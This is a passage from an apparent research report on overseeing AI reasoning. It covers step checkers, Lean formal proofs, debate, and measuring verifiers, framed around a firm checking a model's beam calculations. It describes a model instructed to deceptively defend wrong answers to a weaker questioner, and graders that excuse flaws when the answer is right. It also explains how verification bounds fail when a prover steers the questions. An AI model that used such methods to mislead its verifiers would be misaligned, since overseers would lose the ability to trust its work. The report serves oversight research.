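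This is a demanding standard, because a step can be the best available move without being valid. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, judged a model's moves in puzzle games against programs that calculate the best move. A program that always played the best move solved every Sokoban and Sudoku puzzle but won only 78.6% of Minesweeper games, because the visible numbers sometimes don't show that any cell is safe and the program has to make the least risky guess. Load calculations also contain guesses, such as how stiff the soil under a column is. If ten steps each rest on an independent assumption that is 98% likely to be true, the chance that all ten assumptions are true is only about 82%, even though a checker might reasonably approve each one.

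### From accepted steps to a conclusion

The overseer sees only which steps a checker accepted, and some of those steps may be invalid. The checker's verdicts establish the conclusion only if five conditions hold.

The premises must be true, and they must be the intended ones. Suppose the drawings label a room as an archive and the model reads "office". It looks up the floor load for offices correctly, and every later step is valid, but shelves full of paper are much heavier than office furniture, so the beam is too small. Bhat (2026), in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describes the same weakness in a system that solves tasks by chaining small, separately checked operations. No later check can detect an error in reading the input, because later steps are checked against that reading. Bhat's system therefore requires every piece of text it extracts to be a word-for-word copy from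 the source, which a program can confirm. This rule would stop the firm's model from inventing a room label, but the model could still copy the label of the room next door.

Valid steps guarantee a valid conclusion only if every inference is written down. If a trace adds a dead load of 8 and a snow load of 5 to get 13, the sum is right. But 13 is the total load only if nothing else acts on the beam, and no step includes that assumption. If the trace has left out a wind load, a checker who goes through the written steps will find nothing to reject.

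A checker must be able to judge each step from what that step cites. Suppose step 70 uses "the reaction of 35 found earlier", which the model worked out at step 30 and corrected to 45 at step 62. A checker who sees only steps 30 and 70 will accept step 70. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw just one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

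The checker must examine every step. If one of the 100 steps is wrong, even a perfect engineer who reads 20 of them at random will miss it 80% of the time. Checking every sum with a calculator won't reveal that the wrong combination of loads was added.

Finally, the checker's false-accept rate per step must have a known upper bound that holds for the errors the model actually makes. Suppose the firm tests its checker by altering digits in correct calculations, and the checker catches 99% of the alterations. If the model's mistakes come from reading the wrong row of a table, and the checker has no access to the table, the 99% figure doesn't measure how often the checker catches those mistakes.

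A program can check some steps exactly, which makes the last condition easy to meet for those steps. One operation in Bhat's system expands terms using a fixed dictionary, and a program can confirm that every inserted phrase is in the dictionary and that the original words all remain in order. Another turns a request into a list of tasks, and no program can fully confirm that the list covers what the person wanted. Bhat's checks on steps like this catch some failures but do not prove that whatever passes is correct. A load calculation has both kinds of step. A program can check the sums exactly, but deciding whether the floor will stop a beam from twisting takes judgment.

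### How errors accumulate over 100 steps

When a checker is good but not exact, trace length matters a great deal. Let *e* be the chance that a step is wrong, *m* the chance that the checker misses a wrong step, and *n* the number of steps. Assume for now that errors and misses are independent and that the checker never rejects a good step.

With *e* = 0.5%, the chance that a 100-step calculation contains no error is 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or 60.6%, so 39.4% of calculations contain at least one. The checker accepts a calculation if every step is either right, with probability 1 − *e*, or wrong and missed, with probability *em*. It therefore accepts a share (1 − *e* + *em*)<sup>*n*</sup> of all calculations, and the share of accepted calculations that contain an error is

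1 − ((1 − *e*) / (1 − *e* + *em*))<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the checker misses 10% of wrong steps, it would accept about 637 of the firm's 1,000 calculations, and 31 of those (4.9%) would contain a wrong step. Some of the 31 would contain only trace errors and still give the right beam size.

For small rates, the formula is close to *n* × *e* × *m*, which here gives 100 × 0.005 × 0.1, or 5%. Halving the model's error rate helps as much as halving the checker's miss rate. Errors are more likely to get through in longer traces, and at 1,000 steps the same model and checker would leave errors in 39% of the accepted calculations. Running the checker twice would cut the 4.9% to 0.5%, but only if the second pass caught errors the first had missed at the same rate as other errors.

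In long traces, even a low false-reject rate can exclude most sound calculations. A checker that wrongly rejects 1% of good steps will pass only 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%, of sound 100-step calculations. If it also misses 10% of wrong steps, it accepts only about 233 of the 1,000 calculations, and about 5% of those still contain an error. The extra rejections don't lower that share, because they fall on good steps. To reject no more than 5% of sound calculations, the firm would need a false-reject rate of about 0.05% per step.

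Having an engineer review each rejected step wastes less work than discarding the whole calculation. At a 1% false-reject rate, the checker flags about one good step per calculation, which the engineer can approve so that the calculation continues. This works only if the engineer can judge the step better than the checker did.

### Machine-checked proof

If a checker never misses a wrong step, *m* is zero and the length of the argument no longer matters. Formal proof comes closest to this. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that people use software to check it, and Lean is the most popular among mathematicians.

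In Lean, definitions, statements and proofs are all computer code. Any person or program can write a proof, by any method. A comparatively small program, the *kernel*, then checks every inference against fixed rules. For example, if a proof applies the theorem "if *p*, then *q*", the kernel confirms that it includes a proof of exactly *p* before accepting *q*. The check doesn't depend on the author's honesty or competence, because the kernel relies only on the code.

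A correct kernel meets most of the conditions above by construction. It cannot fill in missing inferences, so authors have to write them all out. Each inference lists what it uses, and the kernel checks every inference and rejects any invalid ones. The premises are a short list of axioms that anyone can print out.

Writing out every step of a proof used to be very slow. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

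The most famous case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function that has many consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Ordinary review could not give much confidence in an argument that long. Even if reviewers missed only one error per million lines on average, the chance that they missed none in 17 million lines would be about one in 24 million.

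The community took a day to confirm the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it on four grounds:

- The statement is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with a separate file that contained only Mathlib's version.
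- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the export, which they read as plain data so that malicious code in the source files could not interfere.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. The second check matters because altering a Mathlib definition could change the theorem's meaning without changing its wording.

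People could be sure of the theorem before they understood the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the machine checks, found no errors, and began writing a readable account of the argument. Two days after the release, the draft of that account was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that it did not prove outright.

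### What a formal proof leaves to trust

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether it is the statement they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so this is false, because 0 + 0 = 0. People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous. If an engineer swaps two limits and asks for a proof that a beam holds under every load above 50 and below 30, the proof is trivial, since no such load exists.

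The mismatch can also be in the description of a result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary. OpenAI had not said otherwise. A reader who assumed that the attached code proved a paper's main theorem would have been wrong about one time in eight.

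A statement also depends on its definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported on Mathlib's definitions and formal statement well before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit the proof. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is harder to assess. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI wrote, and according to Xena, nobody was known to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that it could be proved.

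The kernel itself may have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem. Lean accepted the proof, although it was invalid. Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. The independent checker nanoda did check that part, but the week-old version used on the proof had an unrelated bug, and the proof happened to exploit both. De Moura fixed the kernel an hour after receiving a minimal example.

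In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as evidence that independent checkers add little, and knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported such cases. An AI system from OpenAI had searched the kernel for further mistakes, and nanoda caught every one the system found. This is good evidence that different checkers tend to have different bugs, but Kumar's proof shows that they can fail together.

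Lean's developers have since reduced what users have to trust. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with its own formal proof of consistency, which Claude wrote under heavy human supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted within standard set theory, so it can never accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so the developers made a second version, con-ron, in a different programming language whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. Both checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner, who supervised the work, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

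A formal proof also does not show that the prose accompanying it is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI asked to translate a written proof into Lean succeeds as soon as the code compiles, even if it has replaced a bad argument with a different, valid one. They report that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. The mismatch does not cast doubt on what the Lean code proves, but it does mean that a formal proof of a beam's strength would not show that the model's 100 written steps were valid. Bastounis et al. also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, although a person may be able to resolve a particular one.

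### Why few safety claims can be stated formally

The firm could use formal proof for part of its work. Someone would translate the building code's formulas into Lean, and engineers would vet the translation. For each beam, the model would have to prove that the chosen section is strong enough for the listed loads according to those formulas. Lean's kernel could check all 1,000 proofs, leaving no arithmetic slips or missing inferences to find.

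The contractor, however, wants to know whether the beam will hold. That depends on the steel, the snow and what the tenants put on the floor, and a proof kernel can't confirm any of these. The formulas translated from the building code will also be wrong if the code itself is wrong.

Claims about AI systems are usually harder to formalise than claims about beams. Proving that a model is not pursuing an unstated goal would require a mathematical definition of pursuing a goal that applies to billions of numerical weights, and there is no agreed definition. Even in mathematics, stating a claim formally can take a lot of work. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Bhat found that ordinary software tasks are also hard to formalise. Whether a plan covers what a user intended is a question about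 meaning, and Bhat's system leaves it to a trained model whose reliability is measured, not proved.

### Questioning a stronger prover

Sometimes a verifier can't follow a whole argument but can check selected details of it. Zhang and colleagues give a rule for when the passed checks are enough to justify accepting a claim, even if the model defending it is much more capable than the verifier and is trying to deceive.

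The claim has to stay fixed throughout the review. In each round, the verifier asks for a detail and checks it. Each check needs a *false-pass bound* *q*, meaning that a false claim passes with probability at most *q*, whatever the model answers. The verifier keeps a running evidence value that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the value by 1/*q*, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The verifier accepts the claim when the value reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the largest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim.

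Freivalds' test for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is one check with a proven bound of one half. Suppose the model gives *C* as the product of *A* and *B*. Multiplying large matrices by hand is slow, so the verifier tosses a coin for each column of *C* to make a list *r* of zeros and ones. The verifier multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and checks whether this equals *C* times *r*. If an entry of *C* is wrong, changing only the toss for its column changes the difference between the two results in that entry's row. At most one outcome of that toss can therefore make the results match, so a wrong *C* passes at most half the time.

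Each passed round doubles the evidence value. For *δ* = 1%, the verifier needs a value of at least 100. Six passes give 64 and seven give 128, so it accepts after seven. A false claim passes all seven rounds with probability at most (1/2)<sup>7</sup>, or 0.8%. Like a false-accept rate, this bound limits how likely the verifier is to accept a false claim, not what share of accepted claims are false.

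The proof treats the evidence like a gambler's money. If the claim is false, the evidence is multiplied by 1/*q* with probability at most *q* and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it never grows. A gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, no matter how they decide when to stop. A false claim likewise has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching the threshold.

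### The bound must hold whatever has gone before

The false-pass bound has to hold in every round, after every possible conversation up to that point, and not just on average, though the rounds don't have to be independent. Suppose a verifier always exposes half of all false claims and never exposes the other half, because they involve wind loads, which it can't check. Its average false-pass rate in the first round is one half, but every false claim that passes the first round also passes all the others. After seven rounds the verifier still accepts 50% of false claims, rather than the 0.8% it would accept at most if the one-half bound held in every round.

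The model may also influence what the verifier asks. If its answers after the third round steer the verifier towards parts of the building that the model got right, the last four checks expose nothing. The verifier will calculate that a false claim had a 1-in-128 chance of getting through, but the chance was one in eight. In Zhang and colleagues' solution, the verifier decides before each round, with a fixed probability, whether to use a random check with a proven bound or a question of its own choice. If it uses Freivalds' test in half the rounds on average and the free questions catch nothing, *q* is 0.75 and the verifier needs 17 rounds instead of seven.

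Human mistakes weaken the bound further. If a person carries out each check correctly with probability *c*, the bound becomes 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), since a botched check might pass anything. An engineer who is right 90% of the time needs eight rounds of Freivalds' test to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 1%. A true claim must also pass all eight rounds, and if a botched check might reject it, its guaranteed chance of acceptance is only 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43%. At 99% reliability, seven rounds are enough, and a true claim's guaranteed chance of acceptance rises to 93%.

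Smaller checks can help because they are easier to carry out. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a person who multiplies the matrices directly gets the right answer 93.8% of the time, so the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2%. Five rounds of Freivalds' test, with the same total effort, lower that limit to 3.3%, while a correct product still passes at least 91% of the time. These figures are based on assumptions about how hard each task is for people, and nobody has measured whether people can carry out such checks this reliably.

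Asking an engineer about random steps is a poor substitute for Freivalds' test. If a 100-step calculation has one wrong step, a random choice has a 1/100 chance of landing on it. If the engineer judges each step correctly 90% of the time, more than 300 random checks must pass before the risk of accepting the faulty calculation falls to 5%, whereas checking every step once takes only 100. Each comparison in Freivalds' test depends on all the entries at once, so it has an even chance of revealing a single wrong entry. Few ordinary arguments have a known test that works this way.

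A language model that asks sensible questions does not provide a proven bound either. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend wrong answers to 198 hard science questions while a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned it. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, and 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. The difference could be due to chance. These rates cover two ways of deceiving one verifier, but the acceptance rule needs a bound that holds for every way of deceiving it.

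### Debate

In the methods above, the verifier has to find the weak point in an argument. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second model looks for it. The two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who may know much less than either decides between them. For a load calculation, one model would defend the beam size and the other would look for a wrong step to show the judge. The judge might then need to examine only that step instead of all 100.

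Experiments with human and AI judges give debate some support. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, judges were more accurate when they heard two opposing models than when they questioned a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. With a single model, many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the model obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have a reason to bring out.

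Some versions of debate also have proofs, which model the task as a long computation that occasionally requires a human judgment. They guarantee that a handful of these judgments is enough to catch a wrong claim. The proofs treat the judgments as correct by definition, so they don't cover mistakes by a judge who misunderstands wind loads.

Debate also assumes that the opponent can find the flaw and will point it out. A model might flag that a beam looks too small but be unable to locate the mistake among 100 steps, leaving the judge with nothing specific to check. If both models misread the snow table in the same way, neither will challenge step 12, so the judge will have no reason to look at it.

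## Measuring a step checker before relying on it

An overseer can rely on a step checker only after measuring how often it is wrong. The engineering firm needs a test set of traces that it already knows to be sound or flawed, including some flawed traces that reach the right answer. It runs the checker on this set, measures the share of flawed traces that the checker accepts and the share of sound traces that it rejects, and uses these two rates to calculate the chance that an accepted calculation is flawed.

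Suppose the checker accepts 20% of flawed traces and rejects 10% of sound ones, and that 100 of the firm's 1,000 calculations are flawed. The checker will accept 20 flawed calculations and 810 sound ones, so 20 of the 830 accepted calculations, or 2.4%, are flawed. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(flawed | accepted) = P(accepted | flawed) × P(flawed) / P(accepted) = 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.83 = 2.4%.

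The check has cut the risk from 10% to 2.4%, but the checker's overall accuracy does not show this. The checker judges 80 flawed and 810 sound calculations correctly, so it is 89% accurate. A program that accepted everything would be 90% accurate and leave the risk at 10%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the same warning about judges that accept most answers.

### Estimating how many traces are flawed

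The calculation requires the share of flawed traces, *w*, which the overseer doesn't know. But the acceptance rate contains information about it. If *q* is the share of all calculations that the checker accepts, *a* its false-accept rate and *r* its false-reject rate, then *q* = (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*) + *wa*, and therefore

*w* = (1 − *r* − *q*) / (1 − *r* − *a*).

An acceptance rate of 83% gives an estimated flaw rate of 0.07/0.70, or 10%. The firm can make this estimate for its 1,000 calculations without ground truth for any of them.

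However, this estimate is sensitive to errors in the checker's measured rates. If the false-reject rate were 15% instead of 10%, the same acceptance rate would imply that only 3% of the calculations were flawed. The denominator is the difference between the checker's acceptance rates for sound and flawed traces, so an error in either rate distorts the result more when that difference is small.

The measured false-accept rate is also subject to sampling error. If the firm tests the checker on 50 flawed traces and it accepts ten, the 95% confidence interval for the false-accept rate runs from about 11% to 33%. With the other figures unchanged, between 1.2% and 4.9% of accepted calculations could be flawed. Running the checker on more unlabelled calculations would not narrow this range much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 labelled traces. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge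 Evaluations* (2025) recommends confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from both the labelled and unlabelled samples.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also assumes the checker's error rates are the same in the test as in use. This often fails for the false-accept rate, which depends on the mix of flaws. Suppose 80 of the firm's 100 flawed calculations contain arithmetic slips and 20 leave out a load. The checker might accept four of the 80 and 16 of the 20, for an overall rate of 20%. If the test set contained only arithmetic slips, the measured rate would be 5%, and the firm would expect 0.6% of accepted calculations to be flawed when the true figure was 2.4%.

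### Flawed reasoning with a right answer

Whether the final answer is right can make an even larger difference to the false-accept rate. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a test set called Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning, or VAIR, to measure it. They took school and competition mathematics problems with sound solutions and introduced one of four flaws, always keeping the original answer:

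- *Missing premise.* They deleted a fact from the problem, so the solution relies on a figure that the problem doesn't supply.
- *Shuffled steps.* They put the steps in random order, so some steps use results that come later.
- *Missing step.* They removed an essential inference.
- *Circular reasoning.* A language model rewrote the solution to assert the answer in academic language without deriving it.

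The researchers checked all 1,001 items by hand. They also made two control sets of 861 solutions each, one with sound reasoning and right answers and the other with flawed reasoning and wrong answers. Graders scored each solution from 0 to 3, and any score below 3 counted as a rejection.

The study included nine models, ranging from GPT o1 and DeepSeek R1 to GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, and 195 adults in the United States with at least a secondary education. The adults used the same marking scheme and worked examples as the models. Each adult solved three grade-school problems and graded nine solutions.

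| Task | Accuracy of the nine models | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Accepting sound reasoning with a right answer | 90.5–96.6% | 83.1% |
| Rejecting flawed reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4–99.9% | 80.3% |
| Rejecting flawed reasoning with a right answer | 25.2–83.4% | 74.5% |

Of the flawed solutions that reached a right answer, GPT o1 rejected 25.2%, GPT 5 rejected 51.6% and Claude Fable 5 did best, rejecting 83.4%. GPT 5 therefore accepted 48.4% of these solutions, but a test set in which every flawed solution had a wrong answer would have put its false-accept rate below 3%.

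Models might have recognised the wrong-answer solutions by their style, since a language model wrote them. Sun and colleagues therefore wrote 240 new ones that imitated the original solutions. Four of the five models they retested still rejected more than 93% of these, but Claude Opus 4.7's rejection rate fell to 88.8%. Style may have helped that model, though not enough to explain the main result.

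The comparison with people is less clear. People scored only about six percentage points lower at grading flawed solutions with right answers than at solving problems, a much smaller drop than the models'. But people's 74.5% score comes entirely from grade-school problems, while the models' scores include harder problems, which the models graded less accurately. People also rejected 16.9% of sound solutions, more than any of the models did.

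### Why a right answer hides a flaw

Sun and colleagues suspected that the graders were solving the problem themselves, seeing that their answer matched the one given, and then judging the steps too leniently. They call this *answer confirmation bias*. To check, they had another model classify the graders' written reasoning, or summaries of it where the developer doesn't publish the full text. Graders often solved the problem independently, and they often missed the flaw or made up an excuse for it.

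One problem concerns a 60-mile bicycle trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution goes from the 40 miles remaining after the first stop to an answer of 25 miles between the stops, without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek R1 detected the omission but gave full marks on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction "internally".

These classifications are only rough evidence, because they agreed with human labels about three quarters of the time and a grader's written reasoning may not be what produced its verdict. The researchers also examined the activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) of four models with public weights. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell sound solutions that the model had accepted from flawed ones that it had rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the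 probe was about 89% accurate on new cases of these two types, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. The probe may simply have learned to predict the model's verdict, which would produce the same pattern.

GPT-oss-20B rejected only 23% of shuffled solutions, but a probe trained on all the cases classified 84% of them correctly. The model's activations therefore contained evidence of the shuffling that its verdicts didn't reflect. For missing premises, the probe did no better than the model, so the model may not have detected them.

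The most direct evidence comes from *patching*, replacing some of a model's activations with those from another run. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and increased the final answer by one. They recorded the activations at the position of this wrong answer and inserted them while the model graded the original solution. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts changed from accept to reject, depending on the model. Both versions had the same steps, so the answer must have caused the change.

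However, the grader may have reached some of those new verdicts because of the wrong answer rather than the flaw. In one of the researchers' examples, the circular solution to an algebra problem ended in an expression beginning with 21*a*<sup>5</sup>. After patching changed the 21 to 22, the grader objected that the coefficient should be 21 but didn't object to the circular argument. The experiment therefore shows that a right answer helps flawed reasoning pass, but not that a model would find the flaw if the answer were hidden.

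For the firm, this bias could turn a process check into an outcome check. A checker that works out the beam size itself and approves any steps that lead to that size provides only a second opinion on the answer. That opinion is least useful for the 200 beams that share loads, where the checker's own answer may be wrong too.

### Models trained to check steps

Process reward models score each step, but the three that Sun and colleagues tested were still worse at rejecting flawed solutions when the final answer was right. So was Jev, a model that scores a solution as a whole. The four models rejected 69.5% to 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, but only 41.6% to 67.8% of those with right answers. They caught most circular arguments but only 18% to 49% of missing steps.

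Sun and colleagues suggest two causes. The models may give too little weight to context when a step is correct in itself but does not follow from what came before. The other possible cause is the training labels. If a step's label depends on how often a model reaches the right answer from there, a flawed step can get a good label because a strong model can recover from a gap or a jumbled order.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) adds that training data contain more correct steps than incorrect ones, because even a failed solution usually begins with several good steps. This imbalance can teach a model to give high scores to plausible but wrong steps.

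Some checkers write an assessment of each step before giving a verdict, but the assessment may involve little checking. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) reports that when such a checker wrongly accepts a step, it tends to restate the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. When it wrongly rejects one, it tends to treat a matter of style as an error. Altering the checker's activations made it stricter or more lenient, which suggests that its verdict was often determined before it wrote the assessment. A false-accept rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the false-reject rate at the same setting, and the firm should measure both again if it changes the checker's prompt or threshold.

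### Natural errors behind right answers

VAIR's flaws are artificial, but checkers also miss naturally occurring ones. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected model-written solutions to university-level science and engineering problems. In one example, the solution uses the circumference formula, 2π*r*, to find the area of a circle with a radius of 2 and gets 4π, which happens to be correct.

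Human annotators found that about 17% of responses to 2,500 problems had a right answer but a flawed derivation, whereas Wang and colleagues found a rate near zero on MATH-500. The firm therefore cannot use a published benchmark to estimate its own share of flawed traces.

The PRIME test set contains 2,530 solutions labelled by 18 experts. CompassVerifier-32B, a model designed mainly to compare final answers, judged 73.3% of them correctly but caught only 4.7% of the flawed derivations that reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B caught 45.9% of these, the most of the eight verifiers with published results on them, although its overall accuracy was 81.6%.

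These rates probably overstate how often the verifiers would miss flaws in ordinary work. To make the test difficult, the researchers kept only solutions on which GPT-OSS-120B had given inconsistent verdicts over eight attempts. That selection partly explains the model's score of nearly one half. The verifiers also saw the reference answer, which may have made them more likely to approve anything that matched it. Even so, the gap between 73.3% and 4.7% shows why the firm should separately report results for right answers with flawed reasoning.

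### When a missing step counts as a flaw

Some of VAIR's "flaws" arguably depend on the grading standard. A grader might reasonably give full marks to a solution that skips a step any reader could fill in. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* that experts may prefer a compressed proof because they can supply the omitted steps, whereas a novice needs the detail. VAIR's marking scheme lists logical leaps as errors, but none of its six worked examples loses marks for a missing step. People also performed close to chance on these items.

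The objection has some force for shuffled steps too. If the pages of a load calculation were out of order, an engineer could rearrange them and find every step valid. But the objection has little force for missing premises, where the solution uses a figure without a source. A beam calculation with an invented snow load is flawed in substance as well as presentation. Circular solutions are also flawed by any reasonable standard, since they contain no derivation.

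In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of how much the standard given to a checker matters. They planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in models' explanations of moral judgments about images. A model caught 31% of the omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that explained the types of error. It wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations with either prompt. Much of the initial failure therefore came from not telling the checker what counted as an error. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also raised false alarms to 50% of sound explanations.

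The test set should still include some omissions. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common error in model-written explanations that no one had tampered with. Some omissions are serious. For example, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution to an Olympiad problem that makes a general claim but proves it for only one input. A fairly strong open model accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

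The firm should decide what counts as a flaw before it tests the checker. Under one workable rule, an omission is a flaw if filling it in would take information or judgment that the trace doesn't contain. A trace could skip the sum of 8 and 5, but it would have to include the reason no wind load acts on the beam. Two engineers can label the traces independently to see whether the rule is clear enough. If the firm reports a separate rate for each type of flaw, readers with a different standard can redo the calculation.

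### Planted errors can be easier or harder than natural ones

Planted errors are convenient because the tester knows where they are. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), which studies models that assess security flaws in software, plants errors in valid reasoning to measure a judge before applying it to real traces. But a checker that does well on planted errors may not do as well on real ones.

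Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models on solutions containing planted mistakes, each followed by an admission of error and a correction (*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*). One model then recognised 94% of planted mistakes in Sudoku solutions, but only 8% of the mistakes that a version of the same model made naturally. On multiplication, another model recognised 83% of planted mistakes but only 20% of natural ones.

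The planted mistakes were fairly realistic. In multiplication, when the researchers generated 10,000 planted versions of a step that a model had got wrong, at least one matched the model's own mistake exactly in more than 95% of cases. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to context, because a model's natural mistakes occur where it is prone to them, while planted ones are placed at random. These were very small models checking their own kind of work, so the size of the drop may differ for stronger checkers. But the firm's checker could have a similar problem if it tends to accept the same wrong steps that the model tends to write.

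Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by a model. The researchers asked them to confirm that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. These bugs were more severe on average than a comparison set of natural ones, and people found them harder to spot. The natural set contained only bugs that a reviewer had already caught, so it left out those that nobody had noticed. A test set built from errors that the firm's engineers reported would have the same bias.

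Pandit and colleagues avoided this bias by having experts grade every step of 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent Olympiad-level problems. Grading the 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours. Weak verifiers accepted nearly every step, which lowered their scores because the score combines accuracy on sound and flawed solutions. One process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 on the older ProcessBench but 37.3 on this set, on a scale where random guessing would score about 50.

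The share of errors caught also depended on which model had written the solution. All three of those models, acting as verifiers, caught the largest share of Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes and the smallest share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If the firm replaces the model that writes its calculations, the checker's old error rates may no longer apply, even though the checker hasn't changed.

Pandit and colleagues also found that these models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they wrote correctly, which seems to conflict with VAIR. The difficulty of the problems may explain this. VAIR's problems are easy enough that the models nearly always get the answer right, so their grading can hardly be more accurate than their solving, and they are prone to checking only the answer. On Olympiad problems, the models make many more mistakes of their own, and a checker is limited mainly by whether it can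 follow the argument.

The firm should therefore use both planted and natural errors. Planted errors can show whether the checker ever catches a rare but dangerous flaw, such as a missing wind load. Engineers need to review a random sample of the model's actual calculations to estimate the false-accept rate in normal use. If 10% are flawed, they would have to review about 500 to find 50 flawed ones. It would be less work to audit only calculations that the checker has accepted. If engineers audited 125 of these and found all of them sound, the 3/*n* rule would put an upper bound of 2.4% on the share of accepted calculations that are flawed. They would not need to know either of the checker's error rates to calculate this bound.

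### Hiding the answer and earlier verdicts

A right answer can hide a flaw in the steps, so the firm could remove the final answer before the checker sees them. But steps are harder to judge without an answer. Petrov and colleagues chose problems with known answers partly because an answer makes the work easier for a weak judge, and even expert annotators have hesitated to judge steps without a reference solution. The firm could get both benefits by checking the steps without the answer and checking the answer separately. Hiding the answer may not help much on simple beams, where the checker can easily work it out. The firm could measure the effect of hiding answers by running the test set with and without them.

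The checker should not see earlier verdicts either. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. They gave each judge a one-sentence note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion to the one the judge had reached without the note. The note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. An offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

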